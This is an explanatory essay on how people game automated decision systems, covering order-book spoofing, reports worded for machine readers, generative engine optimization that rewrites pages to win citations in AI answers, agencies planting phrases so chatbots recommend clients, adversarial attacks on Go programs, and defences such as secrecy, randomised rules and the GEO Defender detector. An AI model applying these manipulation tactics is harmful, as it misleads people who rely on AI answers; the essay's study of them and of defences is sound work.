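Hiding the best prices made spoofing unprofitable, so the potential spoofer stopped. In the first market, the other traders recovered about a third of what spoofing had cost them. They didn't recover the rest because hiding the prices also left them with less information. In the second market, they recovered between half and four fifths. A spoofer could try to uncover the hidden prices with small test orders, but in the simulations the effort and risk outweighed the gain.

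Hiding more of the order book can do greater harm than spoofing. In a market with large price shocks, the researchers hid the two best prices on each side, and those orders were often out of date by the time they became visible. In two of the three outcomes they found, no traders read the book. In the worse of these two, ordinary traders gained about 7% less than with the full book, even without a spoofer.

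Individual traders can be more selective about which orders they use. Simulated traders who read the order book learned most from the best bid and ask, and did almost as well when they ignored orders at the second or third price. False orders tend to sit just behind the best price, so traders can avoid them with little loss by ignoring that part of the book, at least until spoofers move their orders elsewhere. Another version of the strategy used the whole book but shifted its chosen price by a random amount. It generally did better than the original, with or without a spoofer, partly because the shift corrected other errors in how the traders learned.

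The Korea Exchange has tried a similar remedy. Until the end of 2001, it published the total volumes of buy and sell orders, and some investors placed orders that were unlikely to trade just to change the apparent balance between the two. According to Tao and colleagues, the exchange stopped publishing the totals in 2002 to discourage this. It partly made up for the lost information by showing the volumes at ten prices on each side instead of five.

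### Reports written for machines

Companies can influence trading algorithms through the wording of their reports, without placing any orders. NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) puts automated downloads of US companies' annual and quarterly reports at 360,861 in 2003 and about 165 million in 2016. Many programs measure a report's tone, in the simplest case by counting negative words. A company can improve its score by choosing different words, even if its business has not changed. This is lawful as long as the report doesn't mislead investors.

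Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, examined whether companies adapt their reports to algorithms. They estimated a company's number of machine readers using automated downloads of its reports and the share of the company owned by investors equipped with AI. Companies with more machine readers tended to file reports that software could process more easily and to avoid words that algorithms treat as negative.

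This pattern could have other causes. Companies that attract sophisticated investors might simply have less bad news, for example. The researchers looked at what happened when the algorithms changed. In 2011, Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list of words that are negative in a financial context. Older, general-purpose lists had included words such as "tax" and "liability", which are usually neutral in a company report. After the new list appeared, use of the words on it fell more at companies with many machine readers than at others. A general wish to sound cheerful wouldn't explain that timing. The researchers ran a second test using the 2018 release of BERT, a Google language model that interprets words in context, and it also pointed to machine readers as the cause.

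As the theory of strategic responses predicts, the response was stronger at companies that had more to gain, such as those that needed outside finance, and at those with less to lose from lawsuits. Companies seem to adapt their speech as well. In the working-paper version, Cao and colleagues report that audio software detected more positivity and excitement in speech from companies with many machine readers.

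Some of these changes help investors and aren't gaming, such as formatting a table so that software can read it correctly. Replacing a word because it is on a list gives investors no new information about the company. Cao and colleagues likewise expect both better dissemination of information and some manipulation. Their study shows that companies adapted, but a change in wording alone doesn't show that investors made worse decisions.

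Large language models make simple word counts less important, so avoiding words on a list should help a company less than it once did. According to *Reading Is Not Using* (2026), these models can take in an entire annual report at once and find a particular footnote within seconds. But the paper distinguishes finding a fact from using it in a judgement, and warns that standard reading comprehension tests don't measure the difference. A model might quote a footnote about a lawsuit correctly when asked, yet give it too little weight in a forecast. That would give companies a reason to put bad news where models find it but underuse it, though it is unclear whether any have started to do so. An investor could test a model for this by moving the footnote into the main text and checking whether the forecast changes.

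## Why competitors keep gaming as the gains shrink

A search page or shortlist has a limited number of top places, so one competitor's gain is usually another's loss. Suppose ten sellers share 100 units of buyers' attention in proportion to the weight a search engine gives their pages. Every page starts with a weight of 1, so each seller gets 10 units. Optimizing a page doubles its weight and costs the equivalent of 4 units, but doesn't improve the product. The first seller to optimize has two elevenths of the total weight and gets 18.2 units, or 14.2 after the cost. The table shows what happens as others follow.

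| Rivals who optimize | Seller's net result if they optimize | If they don't | Gain from optimizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.2 | 10.0 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 10.3 | 7.7 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 7.8 | 6.3 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 6.0 | 5.3 | 0.7 |

The gain from optimizing shrinks as more sellers do it but never disappears, so each seller does better by optimizing, whatever the others do. Once all ten optimize, they divide the attention as before, but each nets 6 instead of 10. A seller who stops alone gets only 5.3. All ten would be better off if they agreed to stop, but the first to break the agreement would gain 4.2. A new trick restarts the process. If a second edit doubles a page's weight again for another 4 units, the first seller to use it goes from 6 to 10.2, and once everyone uses it, each nets 2.

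The number of sellers who optimize depends on the cost. If optimizing costs 5 units, eight sellers do it and the other two are better off saving their money. If it costs more than 8.2 units, nobody does it. A tool that makes gaming cheaper can therefore draw in sellers who had stayed out, even if it works no better than older methods.

### The best edit depends on the rivals

In *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026), Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues at the US bank Capital One measured how web pages fare as their rivals optimize. They gave a language model a question and five pages, then scored each page's visibility, which is roughly its percentage share of the answer and so averages 20. They then had a model rewrite up to four of the rival pages by adding quotations, making a random mix of edits or applying an existing automatic method.

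| Treatment of the page | Score with no rivals optimizing | Average score, with 0 to 4 rivals optimizing |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 20.0 | 18.0 |
| Quotations added | 22.0 | 19.6 |
| Shortened | 23.4 | 21.1 |
| Lists, tables and similar formatting | 23.0 | 22.0 |
| Best earlier automatic method | 28.0 | 25.2 |
| Competitor-aware method | 32.6 | 29.9 |

When all four rivals had optimized, pages with a single type of edit scored lower than an untouched page had scored before anyone optimized, much as injected sentences in résumés stopped helping once most applicants used them. But untouched pages had also lost ground, and the lead from better formatting grew from 3 points to 4. An owner who only compared the score with last year's might wrongly conclude that editing had stopped working.

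Shortening was the best single edit when no rivals optimized, but formatting did better on average across the levels of competition. When a different model, Llama 3.3, wrote the answers, adding quotations was the best single edit both when no rivals optimized and on average.

The competitor-aware method chooses edits after reading all five pages. To train it, the researchers tried up to 50 combinations drawn from 15 types of edit on each set of pages, and taught a small language model to predict which would work. The model's input doesn't include the number of rivals that have optimized. As that number rose from none to four, the method's score fell by 11.4%, the smallest drop of any method. Sourirajan and colleagues attribute this to its choosing edits that rivals had used less. However, the rivals in the test never reacted, and much of the advantage might disappear if they used the same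 tool.

The rewriting that raised the scores also made the pages less accurate. A language model rated the rewritten pages' faithfulness to the originals at 4.9 out of 10, compared with 8.3 for untouched pages. The researchers note that this measure also penalises true additions, and their instructions to the rewriting model forbade invented quotations and numbers. But that model received only the question and the page, so it apparently had no way to check anything it added.

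### Twenty rounds of copying the winners

If losing pages keep copying the winners, the features that distinguish winners may become a worse guide to quality. Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, simulated this with pages from C-SEO Bench. They used 20 questions in each of six domains, with five to ten pages per question, and ran 20 rounds of four steps:

1. **Rank.** Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranks the pages for each question five times, in shuffled order, and the simulation averages the ranks.
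2. **Discriminate.** A statistical model compares the top 10% of pages with the rest on 25 features, such as length, headings, citations and similarity to the question. It picks the five features that best identify the winners. The winners' average values on these five make up the winning profile.
3. **Rewrite.** Each losing page has a 29% chance of being chosen. GPT-5.4-mini rewrites the chosen pages to match the profile, with instructions to keep the facts and invent nothing.
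4. **Evaluate.** At the start and after every five rounds, Claude Haiku 4.5 scores each page from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and usefulness.

The researchers then calculated the correlation between a page's closeness to the winning profile and its quality score. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Domain | Correlation at start | Correlation after 20 rounds | Quality at start | Quality after 20 rounds |
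|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 | 0.063 | 3.51 | 3.62 |
| Video games | 0.129 | 0.062 | 2.27 | 2.23 |
| Books | 0.022 | 0.004 | 3.02 | 2.84 |
| Web | 0.202 | 0.095 | 2.91 | 2.83 |
| News | 0.164 | 0.060 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| Debate | 0.104 | 0.039 | 3.03 | 3.03 |

The correlation fell in every domain, by 0.018 to 0.107. Losing pages had taken on the winners' features without becoming better, much as applicants copied the portfolio link. Both are examples of the causal form of Goodhart's law. But closeness to the profile was only weakly correlated with quality from the start, and the decline wasn't steady. In News, the correlation was 0.191 after 15 rounds, higher than at the beginning, so a simulation that stopped there would have shown a rise.

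Average quality rose in Retail and fell by at most 0.18 points in the other domains. The pages didn't become much more alike, even though CHASE's full name includes the word "homogenization".

Two controls tested whether copying the winners caused the decline. In one, the pages stayed frozen while the ranking continued, so their similarity to each other didn't change. In the other, more informative control, GPT-5.4-mini rewrote pages towards randomly chosen features, and the correlation changed by +0.001 in Retail, +0.014 in Debate and −0.036 in News. In the main simulation, it fell by 0.047, 0.065 and 0.104 in these domains. Copying winners therefore seems to lower the correlation more than rewriting in general does. But the correlation in the Debate control started at only 0.009, so it had little room to fall, and the other three domains had no such control.

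The ranking model also stayed the same throughout. A real search company could change its ranking when a feature stopped indicating quality, and publishers would then copy another feature. Gao and colleagues therefore show what may happen between updates, but not how the contest would end if the search engine kept adapting.

In CHASE, an audit found invented facts in only 3.4% of the rewrites, but quality can fall further when the writers are less careful. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine* (Xu, Guo and Xiong, 2026) simulated a supplier who kept rewriting pages while the answer engine learned to generate warnings about manipulation for its own use. Over five rounds of shopping questions, the pages accumulated unsupported claims, and both the pages and the answers became worse than they would have been without the rewriting.

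### Whether publishers ever settle

Once all ten sellers in the example optimize, none of them has a reason to change. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. It stops the escalation, but the gaming continues and everyone keeps paying for it.

Publishers may never reach an equilibrium, even if one exists. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* (2018) proved that publishers who keep making profitable changes will reach one if the engine ranks pages by their estimated probability of being relevant, but may fail to under other ranking methods. *Competitive Retrieval* (2024) gives an example of such a failure, in which two publishers each divide a page's content among three queries and the page that devotes more to a query wins it.

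| Move | Publisher A's page | Publisher B's page | Queries won by A | Queries won by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.3, 0.4, 0 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| B rewrites | 0.3, 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 0 | 3 |
| A rewrites | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 2 | 1 |
| B rewrites | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0, 0.4, 0.3 | 1 | 2 |

A's page is now B's original page with the order of the queries reversed, and B's page is A's original page, also reversed. The two can swap roles and repeat these moves forever.

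In *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*, Dekel, Madmon and colleagues (2026) examined publishers who compete for credit in AI answers. Each publisher's payoff is its share of the credit minus a penalty for moving its page away from the original content. The shares always add up to 1, so publishers as a group can only lose by editing, as in the example of the ten sellers.

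The simulations had five publishers and up to 1,000 edits. When the page closest to the answer got all the credit, the publishers almost never settled on final versions of their pages, because a small edit could win or lose all of it. When credit increased gradually with relevance, they settled every time, as long as the engine used all five pages to write its answer. They settled less often when it used only some of the pages, as real answer engines do.

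A stable contest isn't necessarily better for users. Giving all the credit to one page hurt publishers the most, but usually produced more relevant answers and citations. An engine can also make the contest more stable by showing more varied results. In *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (2026), simulated publishers always reached a stable state under two ranking rules that do this.

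These models probably make settling look easier than it is. *The Search for Stability* (2023), for example, assumes that publishers know the ranking rule completely. Real publishers have to guess it, and the engine may change it before they finish adjusting.

### The market for optimization

Many companies pay specialists for optimization. The most reliable figures come from the published accounts of Semrush, which sells software for improving online visibility. Its revenue in 2025 was $443.6 million, up 18% from 2024. At the end of 2025, subscriptions to its AI products were worth $38 million a year, up from $4 million at the end of 2024. Its platform for large companies had 579 customers, who paid an average of about $64,000 a year. Clients also use this software for legitimate improvements, so these figures don't measure spending on gaming alone.

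Evertune, a start-up that analyses what chatbots say about brands, had more than 200 clients by early 2026, including makers of drugs, cars, luxury goods and electronics, according to The Star's *Chatbots are the new influencers brands must woo* (2026). Athenahealth, a health-care software company, published 250,000 words aimed at chatbots in six months. The company says chatbots now cite it more often, though they might have done so anyway.

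Agencies spread a tactic by repeating it for many clients, and they can use those clients' websites to do it. FloorDaily's *Search Engines Favor GEO over SEO* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report on the agency First Page Sage, which plants phrases such as "highest-rated for sciatica" on at least ten websites to get a client's hot tub recommended. These sites typically belong to other clients, so each new client gives the agency another place to promote the rest.

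CGTN (2026) reports that one provider in China claimed to have served over 200 clients in a year. Providers there automatically generate misleading articles and post them through many accounts. Some also offer to smear a client's competitors. This makes sense in a contest for a fixed prize, because lowering a rival's weight raises the client's share.

In the example of the ten sellers, an agency that charges 4 units per client earns 40 by selling the same trick to all ten, even though the sellers' positions don't change. It then has a strong incentive to look for a new trick.

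Strong sales don't prove that a service works. Agencies sell packages of paid mentions on pages that AI systems cite, but Search Engine Land sees no substantial evidence that these make a brand appear more often. Fear of falling behind may explain some of the demand. *49% of marketers plan to deprioritize SEO, Typeface survey finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 500 US and UK marketing leaders, many of whom use tactics they consider overhyped. In the same survey, 62% said brands were sacrificing content quality to get AI citations. These figures are weak evidence because Typeface sells marketing software and didn't disclose the exact sample size or how it found the respondents.

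### When competition rewards quality

Competition can lead sellers to improve their products if that is the cheaper way to raise a page's weight. Suppose the search engine in the example starts discounting tricks, so that a trick costing 4 units raises a page's weight by only 30%. A seller who tries it alone nets 8.6, less than the 10 from doing nothing. If real improvement costs 6 units and doubles the weight, the first seller to improve nets 12.2, and five of the ten eventually improve. All ten sellers still net less than 10, but buyers get better products from five of them.

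Independent coverage can have this effect, because it is hard to fake. PPC Land (2026) describes a First Page Sage client who didn't want ChatGPT to say that it was based in China, but major media had already reported that it was, and the agency couldn't do anything about it. The founder of Lorelight, a tool for tracking brands in AI answers, shut it down in 2025 after concluding that the most visible brands simply had good content, strong reputations and mentions in respected publications. Independent coverage helps less with obscure products, as with the hot-dog hoax.

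An engine can also reward substance directly. Xu, Guo and Xiong propose comparing each rewritten page with its previous version. An earphone seller gets credit for making the battery life, weight and sweat resistance easier to find, if the old page supports these facts. The engine gives no credit for phrases such as "industry-leading" and treats them as suspicious if they are new. It then moves less suspicious pages up the list it gives to the language model.

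In a test on shopping questions, this method reduced the rewritten pages' visibility by 14%, bringing it to within about 2% of its original level. Removing suspicious pages altogether cut sellers' visibility to about half its original level. A language model also rated the pages and answers slightly better under the new method. The method still worked better than simple warnings when sellers knew the rule, but it needed the penalty for suspicious edits as well as the reward, because without the penalty sellers collected the reward and kept manipulating.

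The credit depends on what the old page contained, so a false claim about battery life on that page gets as much credit as a true one. A seller who runs a new test and publishes the result gets no credit for it, because the result wasn't on the old page. So the method encourages sellers to present their existing claims more clearly, but gives them little reason to find out anything new.

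## Making a decision system harder to game

An operator can keep its rule secret, rely less on signals that are easy to change, decide partly at random, search for gamed inputs, or ask for evidence that is harder for a gamer to produce than for an honest person. Each defence has a drawback, usually lower accuracy or more time demanded of honest people, and works only under certain conditions.

### Keeping the rule secret

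People find it harder to game a rule they don't know. In the Kenyan phone experiment, the ordinary scoring rule made clearly smaller errors while it was secret. Search companies also depend on secrecy. Google's head of search, Elizabeth Reid, told a US court that "fighting spam depends on obscurity", in an affidavit quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* (2026).

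Reid was objecting to a ruling in an antitrust case. In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta ordered Google to share some search data with rivals, including the "spam score" it gives each page (Fortune, 2025). He wanted to reduce the advantage Google gets from the size of its index. Reid argued that the scores could leak from a rival to spammers, who often buy or hack legitimate websites and replace the content with spam. They could use the scores to find pages that Google considers low-risk. MediaPost's *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order* reports that Mehta later declined to pause the order immediately. The details of the data sharing were still unsettled, so Google couldn't yet show irreparable harm. Google has a commercial interest in keeping the data, but the risk Reid describes is plausible.

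People can also work out a secret rule from its decisions. In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025, revised 2026), Geary and Gouk simulated people who told each other whether a hidden model had accepted them. 5% of the reports were wrong. In a test on credit card fraud data, the hidden model's advantage over their best fully disclosed system disappeared within 100 pooled reports. The simulated people started with a list of models the operator might be using, so real users would probably need longer.

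A résumé service with a thousand clients soon sees 100 decisions, so keeping the rule secret favours people who can pay for what the service learns, or who can afford to probe the system themselves, like the fraudster with 30 SIM cards. Secrecy can also hurt the operator. Geary and Gouk cite research by Ghalme and others in which hiding the rule considerably reduced accuracy under certain assumptions. This may be because qualified people who need to adjust their inputs guess wrong.

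### Giving a signal less weight than the data suggest

The strategy-robust rule in Kenya gave less weight to habits that were easy to change. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2021) explains why the best weight is even lower than the one that fits the data after people have adapted.

In their model, each person has a true quality η and a gaming ability γ. In a simple version, the system sees a signal

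x = η + βγ

where β is the weight that the rule gives the signal. The more the signal counts, the more people inflate it. The rule then makes a decision y = βx plus a constant, and the operator wants y to match η. The constant cancels the average inflation, so η and γ can stand for differences from the average. The error for one person is

y − η = β(η + βγ) − η = β²γ − (1 − β)η

If quality and gaming ability are unrelated and both have a variance of 1, the average squared error is

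β⁴ + (1 − β)²

The first term is the damage from gaming, and the second is the loss from underusing real differences in quality. Their sum is lowest when 2β³ = 1 − β, which gives a weight of about 0.59.

An analyst who fits the rule to data gets a different weight. When the current weight is β, the signal's variance is 1 + β² and its covariance with quality is 1, so the best-fitting weight is 1/(1 + β²). That weight is 1 before anyone games the signal. Repeated retraining settles at about 0.68, where β = 1/(1 + β²). The table splits the error into the part that remains with the best linear use of the data and the extra part from using the data differently.

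| Rule | Weight | Error that remains with the best use of the data | Extra error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the signal | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fit to data from before gaming | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Retrain until stable | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Best weight | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |

In this example, a rule designed without accounting for gaming is no better than one that leaves out the signal. Retraining removes most of the error, and putting less weight on the signal removes about a tenth of what remains. Lowering the weight slightly from 0.68 adds almost no error by itself, because the rule stays close to the best fit. But even a slight reduction gives people less reason to game, so the data become more informative.

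Keeping the weight this low may be difficult. Once the operator uses 0.59, the data from its own system suggest 0.74. An analyst who doesn't know why the weight is low will want to raise it, and routine retraining will bring it back to 0.68. Competition also pushes the weight up, because a bank that underuses credit data is at a disadvantage to other banks. Frankel and Kartik therefore expect a competitive market to end up at the stable weight. A dominant search engine can commit to a flatter rule more easily than one college among hundreds can.

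The argument assumes that some people game more than others, as in the Kenyan experiment. It also assumes that the operator wants to measure only quality, but gaming ability is sometimes useful in itself. A student who is good at preparing for a test may also do well in later courses. In the example, if gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what the operator wants to predict, the best weight is above the stable one.

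When a system uses several signals, the results suggest reducing the weight most on those easiest to manipulate. Frankel and Kartik give the example of a credit score that relies relatively more on the length of a borrower's credit history and less on current utilization, if the history is harder to manipulate. However, a borrower can fake both with a rented account, so the score maker would need to know whose history it is.

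### Using causes instead of correlations

An operator can go further and drop every signal that doesn't cause the outcome. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) shows when this is the best policy.

Suppose borrowers with help from relatives repay a loan if they earn at least $30,000 a year, and borrowers without help repay if they earn at least $40,000. The bank can't see who has help. It can see who has a degree, which is more common among people with well-off relatives but doesn't itself affect repayment in this example. If the bank counts a degree in an applicant's favor, some people will get a cheap degree and then default. If it looks only at income and requires $40,000, everyone it accepts will repay, and people who earn a little less will have a reason to earn more.

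This rule makes no mistakes if everyone earning between $30,000 and $40,000 can raise their income to $40,000 and finds the loan worth the effort. Otherwise, the bank wrongly rejects some borrowers, such as one who earns $35,000 and has help. Góis and colleagues prove the general result under two main conditions. The hidden factor must change the outcome only within a limited range of the causal features, and people must be able to move out of that range. The causal rule then stays optimal if people become willing to make larger changes. Both conditions are demanding, and few borrowers can raise their income by a third to get a loan.

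If the hidden factor affects everyone's chances, the bank has to choose between two kinds of error. If it ignores education, it loses some information about who has help, but this loss can't exceed the uncertainty about the hidden factor. Using education gives it more information at first, but people can change what a degree indicates, and the resulting error has no upper limit. This result uses cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes without limit, but the share of wrong decisions can't exceed 100%, so in practice the choice is less one-sided. The supporting experiments simulated people's responses.

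Dropping every non-causal signal may be unnecessary. Kühne and colleagues propose keeping the ones that people can't manipulate. For example, a hospital that wants to know who has an infection could use a blood test, which the infection affects and the patient can't easily alter, but ignore reported pain. Their "stable blanket" consists of the outcome's causes, the direct effects that people can't influence, and the other causes of those effects. They prove that a model based on it is at least as accurate as one based on causes alone if people want a favourable prediction with little effort, or if an opponent wants the model to be as wrong as possible. The causal model can be better when people have other motives.

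Researchers tested the idea in a light tunnel, a laboratory device with a coloured lamp and several sensors. Each model had to predict an outcome based on one sensor while an opponent interfered with the readings at another position. The model that used all the remaining sensors was the only one the opponent could influence much, and it did worst when the interference was strong. A model that used only the lamp settings resisted the interference, but was less accurate than one that also used two sensors the opponent couldn't affect.

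The experiment also shows how easily an operator can get the causes wrong. A diagram of the device's known causal links implied that the two sensors added nothing, apparently because it left out a hidden influence such as background light. A statistical search for signals that kept the same meaning in three different settings showed that the sensors were useful. Most employers and lenders have no such diagram and may not have data from such varied settings.

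Even the stable blanket can exclude valuable information. In one example from Kühne and colleagues, a signal always matches a yes-or-no outcome when a switch is off, but has a small chance of being wrong when it is on. Because people control the switch, the stable blanket excludes the signal, and the model's predictions are no better than chance. If the switch makes the signal wrong 10% of the time, the average squared error is 0.25 without the signal, while a model that uses it can keep the error at or below 0.09. FICO faced this problem with authorized-user accounts, which matter most for scoring people with few accounts of their own. It announced in 2007 that its next model would exclude these accounts, but instead it only reduced their weight.

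### Deciding partly at random

Suppose an employer can screen applicants by portfolio or by certificate, and faking either one takes effort worth 60% of the value of an interview to the applicant. If the employer always checks the portfolio, faking it is worthwhile. If the employer tosses a coin for each applicant to decide which one to check, faking one gives only a 50% chance of an interview and faking both takes effort worth 120% of the interview's value, so neither is worthwhile, even though everyone knows about the coin toss.

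This works only if one fake costs between 50% and 100% of the value of the interview. If fakes are cheaper, applicants fake both. If they are more expensive, nobody would have faked even one.

Geary and Gouk prove that the best randomised system is never less accurate than the best fixed one, because an operator can always give one model a probability of 100%. To test whether randomising helps in practice, they compared the best single decision tree they found with pairs of trees in which each tree made half of the decisions. Across a range of assumptions about how hard the system was to game, the pairs raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points on credit card fraud, 8 on consumer credit and 15 on house prices. As in the example, there was no benefit when gaming was very easy or very hard. Adding more than two trees helped little. In the best pairs, both trees were accurate, but people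 would have to game each one in a different way.

Unlike secrecy, randomisation still works after people compare their results, because people who know both trees still can't predict which one will be used. But repeated attempts can defeat it. An applicant who can pass only one of the two trees and applies three times has a seven in eight chance of getting through at least once, unless the system reuses the tree drawn for the first application.

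The main objection is that two people with identical applications can get different decisions. A qualified person may also lose a place because the one model that rejects them was picked at random. Geary and Gouk acknowledge this, but point out that a fixed rule strict enough to deter gaming also rejects some qualified people, often those least able to game. They add that applicants need a reason to believe the draw is real, which may require an audit or publicly verifiable random numbers. Rejected job applicants may still find it hard to accept a decision made by chance.

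### Detecting pages written for AI answers

A detector looks for gamed inputs without changing the decision rule. GEO is difficult to detect because a rewritten page can keep all its facts and read smoothly. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) presents GEO Defender, a two-stage defence for AI search.

The first stage retrains a small reranking model, which chooses five of ten candidate pages for the answer. The training examples teach it to rank a rewritten page below both its original version and another relevant, unedited page. A further penalty discourages changes to the order of the unedited pages.

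The second stage gives a list of lessons about which sources to trust to the language model that writes the answer. Another model compiles the list by comparing answers that avoided the rewritten page with answers that used it or wrongly left out honest pages. The list includes both warning signs and signs that a page is probably honest. The answering model needs no retraining, so the method works with commercial models.

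Li and colleagues prepared the defence with 36 examples from three GEO methods and tested it on 616 examples from seven methods. Each test question came with nine ordinary pages and one rewritten page. The table shows averages for five language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The last column compares how much the models used honest pages with how much they used them for the same questions when no page had been rewritten.

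| Defence | Answers that used the rewritten page | Use of honest pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 87.8% |
| Filter for unusual text | 50.0% | 87.7% |
| Fixed warning in the prompt | 47.0% | 83.3% |
| GEO Defender | 6.2% | 94.1% |

The filter for unusual text had almost no effect. The fixed warning worked best on GPT-5.5, but partly because it made the model use fewer sources of any kind. On the same model, either stage of GEO Defender alone cut the use of rewritten pages from 45% to about 10%, and the two together cut it to 5%. The reranker kept the use of honest pages at 99%, compared with 78% for the written lessons alone. The defence also protected substantially against the four methods that were new to it, though less consistently against two of them.

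These are strong results, but the defence probably also takes away citations that some pages would have earned without editing. The rewritten pages were relevant and kept their facts, and half of the unedited pages in *SAGEO Arena* were cited. A drop to 6% nearly removes the rewritten pages from the answers. Li and colleagues define an attack by its malicious purpose, but a publisher who uses the same tool to make a page clearer may leave the same traces. None of the seven methods was designed to get past this defence, and sellers of GEO services would have good reason to look for one that can.

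### When most alarms are false

One page in ten was gamed in that test. In many real collections the share is much lower, which changes what an alarm means. Suppose 1% of 10,000 documents are gamed, and a detector catches 95% of the gamed ones and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones:

- 100 gamed documents × 95% = 95 correct alarms
- 9,900 honest documents × 2% = 198 false alarms

The detector raises 293 alarms, and only 95 (32%) are correct. An operator that rejected every flagged document would turn away about two honest people for each gamer. The two filters in *GEO-BENCH*, which together flagged 10% of honest descriptions, would raise 990 false alarms here.

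The share of correct alarms depends heavily on how common gaming is.

| Documents that are gamed | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 950 | 180 | 84% |
| 1% | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 200 | 5% |

When a detector deters gaming, its flags become less reliable because fewer of the documents it checks are gamed. If 1% of documents are gamed, the detector can wrongly flag only about one in 1,000 honest documents for 90% of its flags to be correct.

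The detector can still save a lot of work if someone checks its alarms. At five minutes per document, a person would need about 24 hours to review 293 alarms and 833 hours to read all 10,000 documents. A second detector with the same error rates could also check the alarms. It would keep about 90 of the 95 gamed documents and only four of the 198 honest ones, so 96% of the remaining alarms would be right. The résumé detector that used simple rules to find suspicious text and then passed it to a language model worked similarly. But the calculation assumes the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. If both tend to flag statistics and quotations, the second will mostly repeat the first one's errors.

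### Making gaming cost more than honesty

The defences so far all accept the signals people send, but an operator can also ask for a different signal, one that honest people can produce more easily than gamers. Frankel and Kartik note that if higher-quality people can always raise a signal more easily, gaming need not destroy any information, because the operator can infer each person's quality from how far they raise it. This is Spence's condition, which cover letters met until language models made them easy for everyone to write.

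A work test can meet the condition. In the first hiring example, the company received 500 résumés with a portfolio link, half of them from good analysts. Suppose it gives all 500 applicants a short supervised task that 90% of good analysts and 20% of weak ones pass. Then 225 good analysts and 50 weak ones pass, so 82% of them are good, slightly more than the share among applicants with a link before people copied it. The company has to run 500 tests and loses 25 good candidates. If applicants can take the test at home with a tool that does the task for them, weak candidates will pass as often as good ones, and the share of good analysts among those who pass will fall back to 50%.

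A deposit can make an imperfect detector more useful. Suppose a shopping site takes $100 from each seller and keeps it if the detector from the previous example flags the listing. An honest seller expects to lose $2 and a gamer $95. If a listing is worth $20 to each of them, the honest seller stays and the gamer leaves. With these figures, any deposit between about $21 and $1,000 would have this effect. But once the gamers have left, only honest sellers lose deposits, so the site needs a fair appeals process. Some honest sellers may also be unable to put up $100, even if they are likely to get it back.

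Checking a source directly often burdens honest people less than either of these. A university can confirm a degree with almost no effort or expense for the graduate, while someone without the degree would have to forge the university's records or bribe its staff. A lender can get income figures from an employer instead of relying on a document the applicant uploads. But the check is only as reliable as the source, and it may confirm the wrong thing. A credit bureau can confirm that a borrower is an authorized user on a 16-year-old account, but this doesn't show whether she repays her own debts. Honest people may also fail a check if their employer or university keeps poor records.

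An operator can combine these defences, for example by using a detector to decide whose claims to verify. The table gives the main condition for each one.

| Defence | Works when |
|---|---|
| Secrecy | People see few decisions, can't easily pool them, and have no right to a full explanation |
| Lower weight | Some people game more than others, and the operator can resist going back to the best fit |
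| Causal features only | The operator knows the causes, and people can improve them enough |
| Causes plus signals people can't manipulate | The operator knows which signals are out of people's reach |
| Random choice between rules | Gaming one rule is worthwhile but gaming all of them is not, and people can't keep trying |
| Detection | Gamed inputs differ from honest ones, and false alarms are rare compared with gaming or someone reviews them |
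| Work test, deposit or checked source | Honest people can meet the requirement for less than the decision is worth to them, and gamers can't |

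## Whether more capable models are harder to game

Most defences against gaming cost the operator accuracy or honest people's time, so it would be convenient if better models made them unnecessary. The opposite view is that gaming limits how far anyone should let AI decide alone, however capable it is. The argument has four steps:

1. Developers test a system on data from before its deployment.
2. Deployment gives people a reason to change that data.
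3. A good test score therefore puts no limit on the system's later error rate.
4. High-stakes decisions therefore need a check from outside the system.

### What a test score can promise

The first two steps are often but not always true. Developers can pay people to attack a system before release, and a patient has little reason to fake an X-ray that a model reads for her own treatment.

The third step is too strong. Suppose a model is wrong about 5% of test cases, and after deployment 3% of the people it judges change their inputs. If the model and everyone else stay the same, its error rate can't exceed 8%, even if it gets all of these people wrong. So when gaming takes too much money or effort to spread, the test score is still a useful guide to the error rate. But we can't tell from the test data how many people will change their inputs. If 60% do, the limit is 65%, which is too high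 to be useful. There is no such limit if gamers can add new cases, as publishers do when they generate thousands of pages.

The fourth step depends on how easily the decision can be reversed and on how it is checked. A buyer can return a bad pair of headphones, but a rejected job applicant rarely gets a second look. A check helps only if the tricks that work on the model fail against it. The check can be automated, as when a lender's system confirms an applicant's income with the employer.

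If more capable models leave people fewer ways to game them, that could weaken the whole argument. The board game Go offers an unusually clean test of whether they do.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups by surrounding them. On each turn, a player can only place a stone or pass. The best programs play far better than any human, and they learn by playing against themselves, so they train against an opponent from the start.

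Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker to beat one fixed version of KataGo, the strongest public Go program. The attacker could look up how KataGo would evaluate any position but had no access to the network's weights. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

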